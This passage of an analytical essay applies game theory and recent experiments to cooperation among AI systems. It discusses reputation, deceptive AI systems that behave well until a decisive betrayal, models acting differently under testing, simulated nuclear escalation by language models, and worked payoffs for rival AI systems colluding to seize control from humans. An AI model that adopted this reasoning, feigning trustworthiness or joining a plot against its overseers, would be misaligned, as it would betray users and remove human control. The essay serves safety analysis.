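Under all eight rules, B keeps its good reputation when it refuses to help C. The rules differ if B helps C. B then keeps its good reputation under "simple standing" but gets a bad one under "stern judging".

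These rules can tolerate some errors if everyone sees the same record. Suppose that each new entry is wrong with probability μ. Under simple standing or stern judging, it follows from the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues that agents will keep helping one another only if

1 − 2μ > c/b.

When the benefit is twice the cost, fewer than a quarter of the entries can be wrong.

Errors do much more damage when each agent keeps its own records. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues ran simulations in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018) in which agents observed 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Cooperating gave the recipient five times what the cooperator gave up. Four of the eight rules almost disappeared, including simple standing and stern judging. Only "consistent standing" usually won out, and even when it was common, the cooperation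 rate rarely rose above 65 per cent.

A single disagreement can spread in these simulations. If B wrongly believes that C is bad and refuses to help it, agents with a better opinion of C will judge B to be bad. Agents that still think well of B will then disapprove of anyone who refuses to help B. Rival AI systems could prevent such disagreements by relying on one shared record of reputations, but an error in that record would mislead all of them, and whoever controlled it could ruin any system's reputation.

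### When a bad agent has a good record

Economists also use "reputation" to mean what others believe about an agent's type, such as whether it is honest or only acts honestly when that benefits it. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) used this idea to explain why a selfish player might imitate Tit for Tat until near the end of a game of known length. Andreoni and Miller tested this explanation on human subjects in a 1993 article with almost the same title. They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely subjects thought their opponent was to be altruistic or irrational. The results strongly supported the theory.

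The same theory implies that a good record can be a poor reason to trust an AI system. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is bad, meaning it will betray its users whenever it gains by doing so. In each of ten rounds, the system gets 1 if it behaves well. It can instead betray its users and get 3, but then nobody trusts it again and it gets nothing more. A bad system does best by behaving well for nine rounds and betraying its users in the tenth, for a total of 12. After nine rounds, its record is identical to a good system's, so the chance that the system is bad is still 10 per cent.

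A clean record is evidence of good character only if a bad system would probably have spoiled it. If a bad system had a 20 per cent chance of slipping up in each round, nine clean rounds would reduce the probability that the system was bad from 10 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

Whether that is low enough depends on the stakes. Suppose users gain 1 by trusting a good system and lose L by trusting a bad one that betrays them. If the chance of betrayal is 10 per cent, they should trust the system only if L is below 9. If the chance is 1.5 per cent, the limit rises to about 67. The same record could justify giving a system routine work but not control of a country's weapons.

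If the bad system doesn't know when the relationship will end, but gets 1 per round and always has a 95 per cent chance of another round, it can expect 20 in total from behaving well. It will therefore pass up any betrayal worth less than 20, even if it cares nothing about its users, but might take one worth 50. Watching it resist thousands of small temptations would give us little evidence of what it would do with a large one. A chance to seize permanent control is the extreme case, because a system that succeeded would no longer need anyone's trust. Other AI systems would have the same difficulty judging a rival by its record.

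Imitation still helps people while it lasts, because they get good work from the system and time to find other evidence about it. They could examine how the system reaches its decisions, or stage an opportunity that appears to be decisive. But a staged opportunity only works if the system believes it is real, and *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that models can behave differently when they are being tested.

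An agent may also want a reputation for aggression. In another 1982 paper, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that an established firm might fight a new competitor at a loss so that others would expect the same treatment and stay away. An AI system with many rivals could likewise have a reason to carry out a threat against one of them, even at some harm to itself and even if, ignoring the other rivals, a bargain would have been better for both.

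### Names, copies and updates

Reputation can't restrain an agent that can easily change its name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that agents can still cooperate a good deal if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from established members.

In a prisoner's dilemma where everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can defect, change its name and defect again, getting 3 each round instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. If newcomers instead have to cooperate in their first round while their partners defect, an agent that defects and renames itself gains 1 but then gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round. The agent therefore gains nothing by renaming itself if the continuation probability δ is at least ½. But honest newcomers also get 0 in their first round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where agents can change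 their names and sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation. They also considered entry fees, which would keep out some honest agents, and free pseudonyms that agents could not replace.

It isn't clear what an AI system's reputation should attach to, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model. If each copy has its own reputation, the developer can discard any copy that gets a bad one and start another. If all the copies share a reputation, one betrayal harms them all, which makes small betrayals less attractive. But a shared reputation also gives bad copies a reason to wait for an opportunity they can exploit together.

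Updates cause a similar problem. If a model loses its reputation whenever its developer retrains it, it has less to gain from building one. If the new version inherits the reputation, people may trust it because of what a different version did.

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory. Before any agent could enter the market, including one created by another agent, its identifier would have to be linked to the verified legal identity of its owner. This would make renaming harder, though an owner might still be able to start again under a new company. It would also make the owner answerable for what the agent did, which helps only if the owner can control the agent.

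### False records and partners that can't refuse

An owner could also create many agents that build up excellent records by doing business with one another. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns, such as groups of agents whose transactions form a circle. They would also store each agent's actions in a ledger that nobody could alter without detection, though an entry could still have been false when it was recorded.

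If agents can't trust reputation records, they may stop using them. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misreport other players'. When outside information became unreliable, players tended to ignore it and rely only on their own experience, which is little help with a stranger.

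Accurate records are also useless if agents can't act on them. A company that has built its operations around one AI system may keep using it after a betrayal because it can't afford to switch. Records don't help against a system that can take what it wants by force, because it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

Reputation works better when agents can choose their partners. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled agents that could choose whom to help within their group. Partner choice produced almost complete cooperation, whereas random pairing led to cycles of cooperation and defection. Reputation could therefore be a stronger restraint when many suppliers of AI systems compete than when there are only one or two.

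Tomašev and colleagues would add penalties that don't depend on each partner refusing to deal with the agent. The market could revoke a misbehaving agent's identifier, and an agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work. It would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If the bond is 10 and the overseer detects 60 per cent of betrayals, the bond alone deters betrayals worth less than 6. But the bond can't deter a system that expects to gain control of the overseer as well.

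### Whose opinion counts

If AI systems depend on one another's help and keep accurate records, a system that cheats another will find it harder to get help later. Cheating a human will have the same effect only if the system's future partners hold that against it.

The earlier threshold can be adapted to this case. Let c be what a system gains by mistreating a person, b the value of a future partner's help, and h the share of future partners that would withhold help if they knew. Reputation protects the person if

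qh > c/b.

Suppose q is 0.9. If mistreating the person is worth half as much as a partner's help, more than 56 per cent of partners have to object to deter it. If it is worth a tenth as much, 12 per cent is enough. If only humans object and they make up a fifth of the system's partners, their refusals deter mistreatment worth up to 18 per cent as much as a partner's help. Humans could therefore lose this protection as AI systems do more business with one another, even if no system becomes more hostile.

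The norms that support cooperation among AI systems could make things worse for humans. Under the leading eight, agents can refuse to help those with a bad reputation without losing their own good one. If AI systems gave humans a bad reputation, perhaps because people had shut systems down or broken agreements with them, a system could stop helping humans without damaging its own reputation. Under stern judging, a system that kept helping humans would lose its good reputation.

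Some psychologists have proposed that human reputation systems tend to work only within a group, but the evidence is mixed. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, divided 604 people in Japan into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The participants then rated people who had either given money to someone or refused to. They rated refusals more harshly when the person refused had a good reputation, whichever group was involved. But when they rated people who had given money, the recipient's reputation mattered more if both giver and recipient belonged to the rater's own group.

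AI systems might have a selfish reason to care how another system treats humans, because a system that breaks a promise to a person might also break one to another AI. This inference is reasonable if the same disposition governs both kinds of promise. But a system might reliably keep its promises to anyone able to retaliate and break its promises to everyone else. AI systems strong enough to retaliate could then safely keep dealing with it.

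## How language-model agents behave when their payoffs conflict

The theories of repetition and reputation describe agents that work out their best strategies and expect others to do the same. Researchers have tested whether language models playing the same games behave as the theories predict. CoopEval is the most useful starting point because it tests the same models under several arrangements, each of which should make cooperation in each agent's interest.

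### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players can each contribute 1. Each contribution grows to 1.5 and is split equally among all three, so a player gets back only half of its own contribution.

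The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers ran Gemini both with and without reasoning and counted it as two of their six models. They told every model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

Besides the plain one-off games, the models played under four kinds of mechanism:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
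- **Reputation.** The chance of another round was the same, but partners changed every time. In one version, a model saw its partner's recent games. In a richer version, it also saw the recent games of its partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediators.** A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect otherwise. A player then loses nothing by delegating.
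- **Contracts.** A contract transfers points between players according to what they do. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 1.5, it ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, compared with 1 for defecting, so cooperation is the best response to either move.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

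The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's games only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.23 | Not tested |
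| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the richer form of reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain full cooperation between rational players, as long as the chance of another round is high enough in the games that repeat. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under each mechanism, so we can't tell from the theory how well any of them will work in practice.

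### Why selection favoured cooperators

The simulation of selection started with equal numbers of each model. Higher-scoring models then spread, as they might if users switched to whichever agent earned them more. This changed the mix of models but not how any model behaved.

In the one-off games, a defector always outscores a cooperator it meets, so selection eliminated the little cooperation there was. Repeating the game can make selection favor cooperation instead. Suppose some agents play grim trigger, the rest always defect, and δ is 0.8. Two grim-trigger agents expect 10 points each over the whole game, and two defectors expect 5 each. When the two types meet, the defector expects 7 and the grim-trigger agent expects 4. Grim trigger therefore scores higher on average when more than a quarter of the population plays it. The models in CoopEval seem to have started above a similar threshold.

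Under mediation, selection mostly removed models that used the mechanism badly. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when doing so would have raised their payoff. GPT-4o's average payoff was 0.24, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. As the weaker models disappeared, the others met more partners that delegated.

Selection doesn't always help, as Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game modelled on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever they have kept. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes least does better than the others unless the catastrophe is certain.

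When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games after selection, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers picked models at random. In a population of 30 that mixed into random groups, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. This is partly because an agent in a larger population also competes with members of other groups, so it suffers if its own group fails.

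A world with a handful of powerful AI systems may be more like the single group. If developers copy whichever system does best against its immediate rivals, they may select for behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. The optimistic result in CoopEval depends on mechanisms that make defectors earn less. The climate game had no such mechanism, so a low contributor could profit at the group's expense.

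### Why reputation did worse than theory allows

Reputation did not work in CoopEval, although it should have, since the chance of another round was high enough and the models could see one another's records. Richer records made the results worse, even though in principle they should have helped by showing whether a partner had defected against a cooperator or only refused to help a defector.

The models seem to have treated the records mainly as grounds for suspicion. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. The models cited uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of the explanations they gave for their decisions, and never cited reciprocity. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, most models undercut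 or free-rode in at least half of their first rounds, so they started with bad records.

In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the models were less likely to play again, even though this should have weakened their reason to protect a good reputation. This suggests that the models weren't reasoning about their reputations in the way the theory assumes.

An October 2026 study seems to contradict this. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. Before the game, they described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner played either a generous or an extortionate strategy, and a picture of its face showed an emotion after every round.

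| What the researchers varied | Cooperation by the models |
|---|---|
| Good reputation | 61.9% |
| Bad reputation | 41.5% |
| Generous strategy | 91.2% |
| Extortionate strategy | 17.7% |

The emotions their partners showed had no overall effect on these models, although older models had cooperated about 11 percentage points more with partners that showed cooperative emotions than with partners that showed competitive ones.

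De Melo and colleagues gave each model a label for its partner, and the two then played together for 20 rounds, so the model could soon judge the partner by its play. In CoopEval, by contrast, partners changed every round, and each model had to interpret a record of its partner's moves while building a record of its own. Models can therefore respond to a clear reputation without being able to maintain a system of reputations among themselves. In a world of many AI systems, they would need to maintain such a system unless someone trustworthy supplied the labels.

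### When longer memory hurts

Tit for Tat needs to remember only one round, and a longer memory may make an agent less forgiving. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven open models through the same four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers varied how many past rounds it could see, from none to 80.

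Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when its memory covered two rounds and 21 per cent when it covered 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at around 95 per cent or more once the models had some memory.

The content of the history contributed to the decline, not just its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and most of the lost cooperation returned. This fits the problem of echoing mistakes described earlier, since agents given a long record still see every past defection.

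Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After this training, the model cooperated more in all four games when it could see 80 past rounds, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. CoopEval found no such effect of memory in repeated games, though it compared only histories of two, three and four rounds.

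### Differences between developers

It may matter which company built a rival AI system, because models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. The models performed similarly to one another at coordination and competition; coordination scores, for example, ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

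New versions could also behave very differently from old ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A system that had learned to trust one version of a rival could therefore badly misjudge how the next version would behave.

The cooperation rates give only a rough ranking of the models. The nine most capable models played only scripted opponents, once per combination of game and opponent, while the cheaper ones also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected, so the overall rate for a model like this depends heavily on how many of its opponents were defectors. GPT-5 Nano's low rate is more informative, because the model almost never cooperated, whatever its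 opponent did.

The models also handled a known last round differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten, when nobody could punish it for defecting. de Melo and colleagues found that, against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. None of these models followed backward induction all the way to the first round, so a known last round reduced cooperation less than the theory predicts. But a rival that knew which model it faced would know when to expect it to defect.

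### Cooperation out of habit

A model can also cooperate at a high rate because it responds little to the stakes. In the climate game, contributing is pointless if there is no risk of catastrophe. Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed anyway, and three of them gave about half of what they had. When the prompt added that only the model's own cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its contribution from 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 20 to 1.4, but Grok 4.20 still gave nearly everything.

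Most of the models didn't adjust their contributions to the size of the risk even with this instruction. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at a 10 per cent risk (8 units) and its full share at 90 per cent (20 units). When asked separately, several models could identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

Habit may also explain another result that seems to conflict with CoopEval. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with fixed and changing partners. Human cooperation fell from 56 to 29 per cent when partners changed, but most of the models kept cooperating. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. An agent that cooperates by default will do so even without the prospect of meeting the same partner again,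 but it is also easy to exploit, and selection might remove it.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling some models how similar their partner is can lead them to cooperate, as evidential reasoning about copies would suggest. This information helped least in the three-player public goods game, where DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time. One reason may be that similarity is less reassuring in a group. If each of two partners independently has a 50 per cent chance of choosing as you do, the chance that both will is only 25 per cent.

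### Whether greater capability brings more cooperation

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language-model agents sharing a common resource failed to keep cooperating. The same year, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes found that cooperation developed differently over successive generations of agents depending on the underlying model. Two 2025 papers, one by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado and the other by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reported that reasoning models were more likely to free-ride than models that answered directly.

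CoopEval complicates that last finding, because recent models without reasoning also defected in the one-off games. Defecting was the right choice, since the researchers had told the models to maximise their own points. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of these games, but did worst once mechanisms rewarded cooperation. It sometimes identified one move as best and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The more capable models in this comparison matched their cooperation more closely to whether it earned them points.

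Other evidence fits this pattern less well. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step often reduced cooperation, even though the game was likely to last a long time. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its smaller ones, but that cooperation fell steeply across generations of OpenAI's small models. Training choices seem to matter at least as much as general ability.

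Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability won't solve the problem if developers keep training AI in the usual way. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Developers train and test models against a world that doesn't respond, such as a fixed body of text or a fixed benchmark.
2. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it.
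3. The harder a system exploits past patterns, the more reason others have to change them, so its strategy undermines itself.
4. A system can't avoid this by predicting every response, because its own arrival creates situations without precedent and others may react to the prediction.

In the example, rival booking systems learn to reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use. The restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though every system has done its job well. The first three steps apply the earlier point about fixed transition rules to training, and they give a persuasive account of how things can go wrong.

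CoopEval provides the best evidence against the conclusion. The models it tested had ordinary training, yet they designed contracts that made cooperation the best choice in 94 per cent of cases in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. They also accepted most of the contracts that won the vote. Models may learn how others respond from the many human accounts of bargains, promises and retaliation, even if they don't interact with anyone while training on that text.

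Trivedi and colleagues would probably not be convinced. In response to a similar argument, they say that cooperation emerges in experiments with repeated play and identifiable partners because the researchers have built in the conditions for it. In practice, AI systems may be anonymous or change after an update. CoopEval also enforced every contract. And by "cooperation" they mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, so even a group of models that always made the cooperative move might fail their test. For example, pricing algorithms that learn to collude cooperate with each other, but Trivedi and colleagues count the result as a bad equilibrium. Their argument is a good reason to test systems against partners that adapt, but it doesn't show that ordinary training can't produce a system that copes with them.

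### Simulated nuclear crises

Most of these games offer two or three moves and small, fixed payoffs. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave models a much more complex conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could do something else.

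Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats and expected a conventional attack. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had announced once the conflict turned nuclear. Both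 cases illustrate the earlier warning that a good record when stakes are low may be a poor guide to behaviour when they are high.

We can't estimate from these results how often AI systems would start a war. There were only 21 games, and Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines. In some scenarios, backing down could lead to further losses, which gave the players a reason not to concede. The models may also have been playing the kind of leader they associated with such a story. The absence of concessions is still worrying, because the bargaining theory of war assumes that each side will accept a poor deal if fighting would be worse.

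### What assigned payoffs can show

In these experiments, researchers chose the payoffs, and many told the models what to pursue. A model that defects to raise a score set in its prompt may just be following the user's instructions. An advanced system with its own objectives might play the same game very differently. Its rivals would also have to work out what it wanted, whereas the players in CoopEval could read one another's payoffs in the rules.

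Even the behaviour of current models depends on details that should make no difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which leaves the players' incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27 and 91 per cent depending on the factor. Grok and Qwen also cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence about a model's character and even weaker evidence about its successors.

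Small games are better for testing whether an agent with a given goal can find a cooperative solution when one exists. CoopEval shows that several models can do this when someone else enforces the deal, but find it much harder when they have to judge strangers by their records. More capable systems may well improve at both. But CoopEval's players could not break a contract, tamper with a mediator or eliminate a partner, the moves that make conflict between powerful systems most dangerous.

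Researchers could add such moves, for example by testing the earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a defection may eliminate the victim. With CoopEval's continuation probability of 0.8, cooperation should stop being worthwhile once the chance of elimination exceeds 37.5 per cent, and an experiment could check whether the models' behaviour changes at that threshold.

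## Whether several AI systems would restrain one another or combine against humans

In most of the experiments described so far, cooperation was the good outcome, and nobody outside the game lost by it. But if humans hold something that AI systems want, two systems may cooperate at our expense. One hope is that rival systems would instead hold one another back, as rival states sometimes do. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

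1. The systems have different goals.
2. No system is strong enough to defeat all the others.
3. Each would do worse by its own goals if another took over.
4. Each therefore resists any attempt by another to take over.
5. So no system takes over, and humans are safe.

The writer David Brin argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that only AI systems will soon be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating or lying, so people should get them to compete and report on one another. He thinks this requires giving each system a separate sense of self.

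Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that several superintelligent systems would probably be safer than one. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a 10 per cent chance of being safe. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and humanity might have some influence as a junior partner in a coalition, as small states do. Their main worry is that people could become casualties of a long war between the systems.

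If each of ten systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of sharing our values, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. But if developers train all ten in similar ways, the systems may all fail to share them, and having ten would then improve the odds only slightly over having one.

The first premise is probably true of systems that work for different owners, but it doesn't establish the third. Suppose A wants only to find prime numbers and B wants only to build telescopes. A world run by B might be worthless to A, but so might a world in which humans stay in charge and shut A down. A has a reason to resist B only if A would get some of what it wants in a world B didn't run.

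### Whether several systems would remain several

The second premise fails if the first highly capable system can eliminate its rivals before they can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how likely this is the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first system starts preparing an attack as soon as it is able to, and the second does the same with a defence. The first ends up alone if

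attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the first's.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 15, but the defender starts after a lag of 20 days. The attack is ready on day 30 and the defence on day 35, so the attacking system wins even though the defence takes half as long to prepare. If the lag is only 10 days, the defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive.

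Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months but attacks and defences to take days. With the probabilities they suggest for this case, the chance that one system ends up alone is at least 92 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the lag, which is hard to predict. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research so much that one country gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. But they also cite Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

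The model also assumes that the leading system attacks automatically and never bargains. It might instead prefer a deal to a risky attack, which would leave more than one system. Or the two systems might merge their objectives and become one without fighting.

Humans may not survive even if both systems do. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers anyone who has no defence against it, and B's defence protects B but not necessarily humans. Humans would need their own defence, or B would need a reason to extend its defence to them.

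### Leaving resistance to others

The fourth premise faces a free-rider problem. Suppose any one of several systems could stop a takeover but would lose 10 units by doing so, while each would lose 40 if nobody stopped it. Each would prefer that another system act. In the equilibrium where each decides at random whether to act, with the same probability, adding systems raises the chance that nobody acts, from 6 per cent with two systems to 18 per cent with five.

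The systems could avoid this by agreeing in advance who should act. But they might agree to stop only attacks on one another.

### What rivals could gain by combining

Critics of the balance-of-power argument object most strongly to its last step, because a system that would resist a takeover by any one rival might still favor a joint takeover.

Suppose AI systems A and B each value control of the whole world at 100 and control of half of it at 50. Each gets 10 while humans are in charge. If the two combine against humans, they have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and splitting the world equally. If they fail, humans shut both down and each gets nothing. Each system therefore expects 30 from combining, compared with 10 now. Combining would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 20 per cent, even if the systems had different goals and neither cared about the other.

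Exactly opposed goals would remove this incentive, because A and B would have nothing to gain from any deal with each other. But developers would find it hard to create such a pair, because reversing the sign of a reward in training, though easy, doesn't guarantee that the resulting system will have the opposite goal.

European states fought one another for centuries, but in the late nineteenth century they divided up most of Africa with little fighting among themselves. African rulers who sided with one colonial power against another often lost their independence anyway.

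One explanation is that the colonial powers could negotiate with one another more often than with local rulers, and understood one another better. AI systems might have the same advantage over people. If humans offered A a reward for betraying B, B could learn of the offer and make a better one before the humans could respond. The two systems might also be able to verify each other's promises in ways that humans couldn't.

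Critics add that if people understood an AI system well enough to make a reliable deal with it, they could negotiate with it alone and wouldn't need a rival to restrain it. This goes too far, because a second system could still improve people's bargaining position. But it does mean that even with several systems, people would still need to be able to tell which ones will keep a deal.

### Whether a conspiracy would hold together

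The engineer Eric Drexler thinks many safety researchers have assumed that AI systems would collude against humans but have not shown that this is inevitable. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly. It is much harder among many different systems that have limited contact, make one-off decisions and know little about their wider circumstances, especially if a single defector can make the plan fail.

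Developers can influence all of these conditions and often have ordinary reasons to choose the safer ones. For example, they can get better answers by having several different systems propose plans and others look for faults. In Drexler's scheme, humans then choose among the plans, and specialised systems carry them out in small steps while others monitor the work.

A larger number of AI systems can discourage a conspiracy among them. Suppose a system gets 10 if a plot succeeds, nothing if another system exposes it, and 2 if it exposes the plot itself. It thinks each of the others will independently keep quiet with probability 0.9. If there are 5 others, joining the plot is worth 5.9 on average, so it joins. If there are 20, joining is worth 1.2, so it reports the plot.

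However, if the systems reason alike, their decisions won't be independent. A system that is certain the others will keep quiet should join the plot regardless of how many others there are, because a payoff of 10 is better than 2. Universal silence therefore remains an equilibrium unless humans can offer an informer more than its share of a successful plot and the informer believes they will deliver it.

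Having more systems can even help conspirators if the plot doesn't need all of them. Suppose any three willing systems are enough, and each system is independently willing with probability 0.1. The chance that at least three are willing is less than 1 per cent among 5 systems but 89 per cent among 50. Whether the plot succeeds then depends on whether the remaining systems can stop it.

Limiting communication between AI systems may not prevent collusion either. In a 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied learning programs that traded in a simulated financial market. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they learned to trade cautiously and made larger profits than competition would have allowed. In some conditions, they sustained this caution by responding to aggressive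 trading with a period of tougher competition. In others, each program permanently abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses.

This second route to collusion doesn't require any program to understand its rivals. But the experiment also fits Drexler's account, because there were few traders, they were similar, and they met repeatedly. The experiment is weak evidence about whether AI systems would conspire to seize power, because they can't practise that thousands of times and learn from the results.

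Drexler's argument is convincing about what people could build, but it shows much less about what rival companies will build, because their agents may run for months, communicate over the internet and deal repeatedly with the same partners. Careful developers also can't stop careless ones from connecting their systems in riskier ways. Drexler accepts that people may deploy AI irresponsibly or maliciously, and he proposes using well-designed groups of systems to develop defences against whatever others build.

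### Three parties and one prize

How well humans would do in a contest between coalitions depends on what each coalition could achieve. Suppose that humans and two AI systems, A and B, are dividing a prize of 100, and that a group will break any deal that gives its members less in total than they could seize together. Economists use the term "the core" for the set of divisions that no group would break.

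Suppose first that any two parties can seize the whole prize of 100. If A and B take 50 each, humans can offer A 60 to change sides and keep 40 for themselves. B can then offer humans 50 to abandon A, and so on. No division is stable, because a stable one would have to give each of the three pairs 100. Adding up the pairs' shares counts each party twice, so the three parties would need 300 / 2 = 150 in total, which is more than the prize.

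Humans are then as good a partner as either AI system, but they aren't safe. One of the three possible winning pairs is the two AI systems, which might make their victory permanent before humans could make another offer.

If A and B can instead seize everything together, and humans add nothing to any coalition, A and B will reject any deal that gives them less than a combined 100, so every stable division leaves humans with nothing. The table shows these two cases and two others. In all four, no party can seize anything alone.

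| A and B can seize | Humans and one AI system can seize | All three can obtain | Humans' share in a stable division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | No stable division |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
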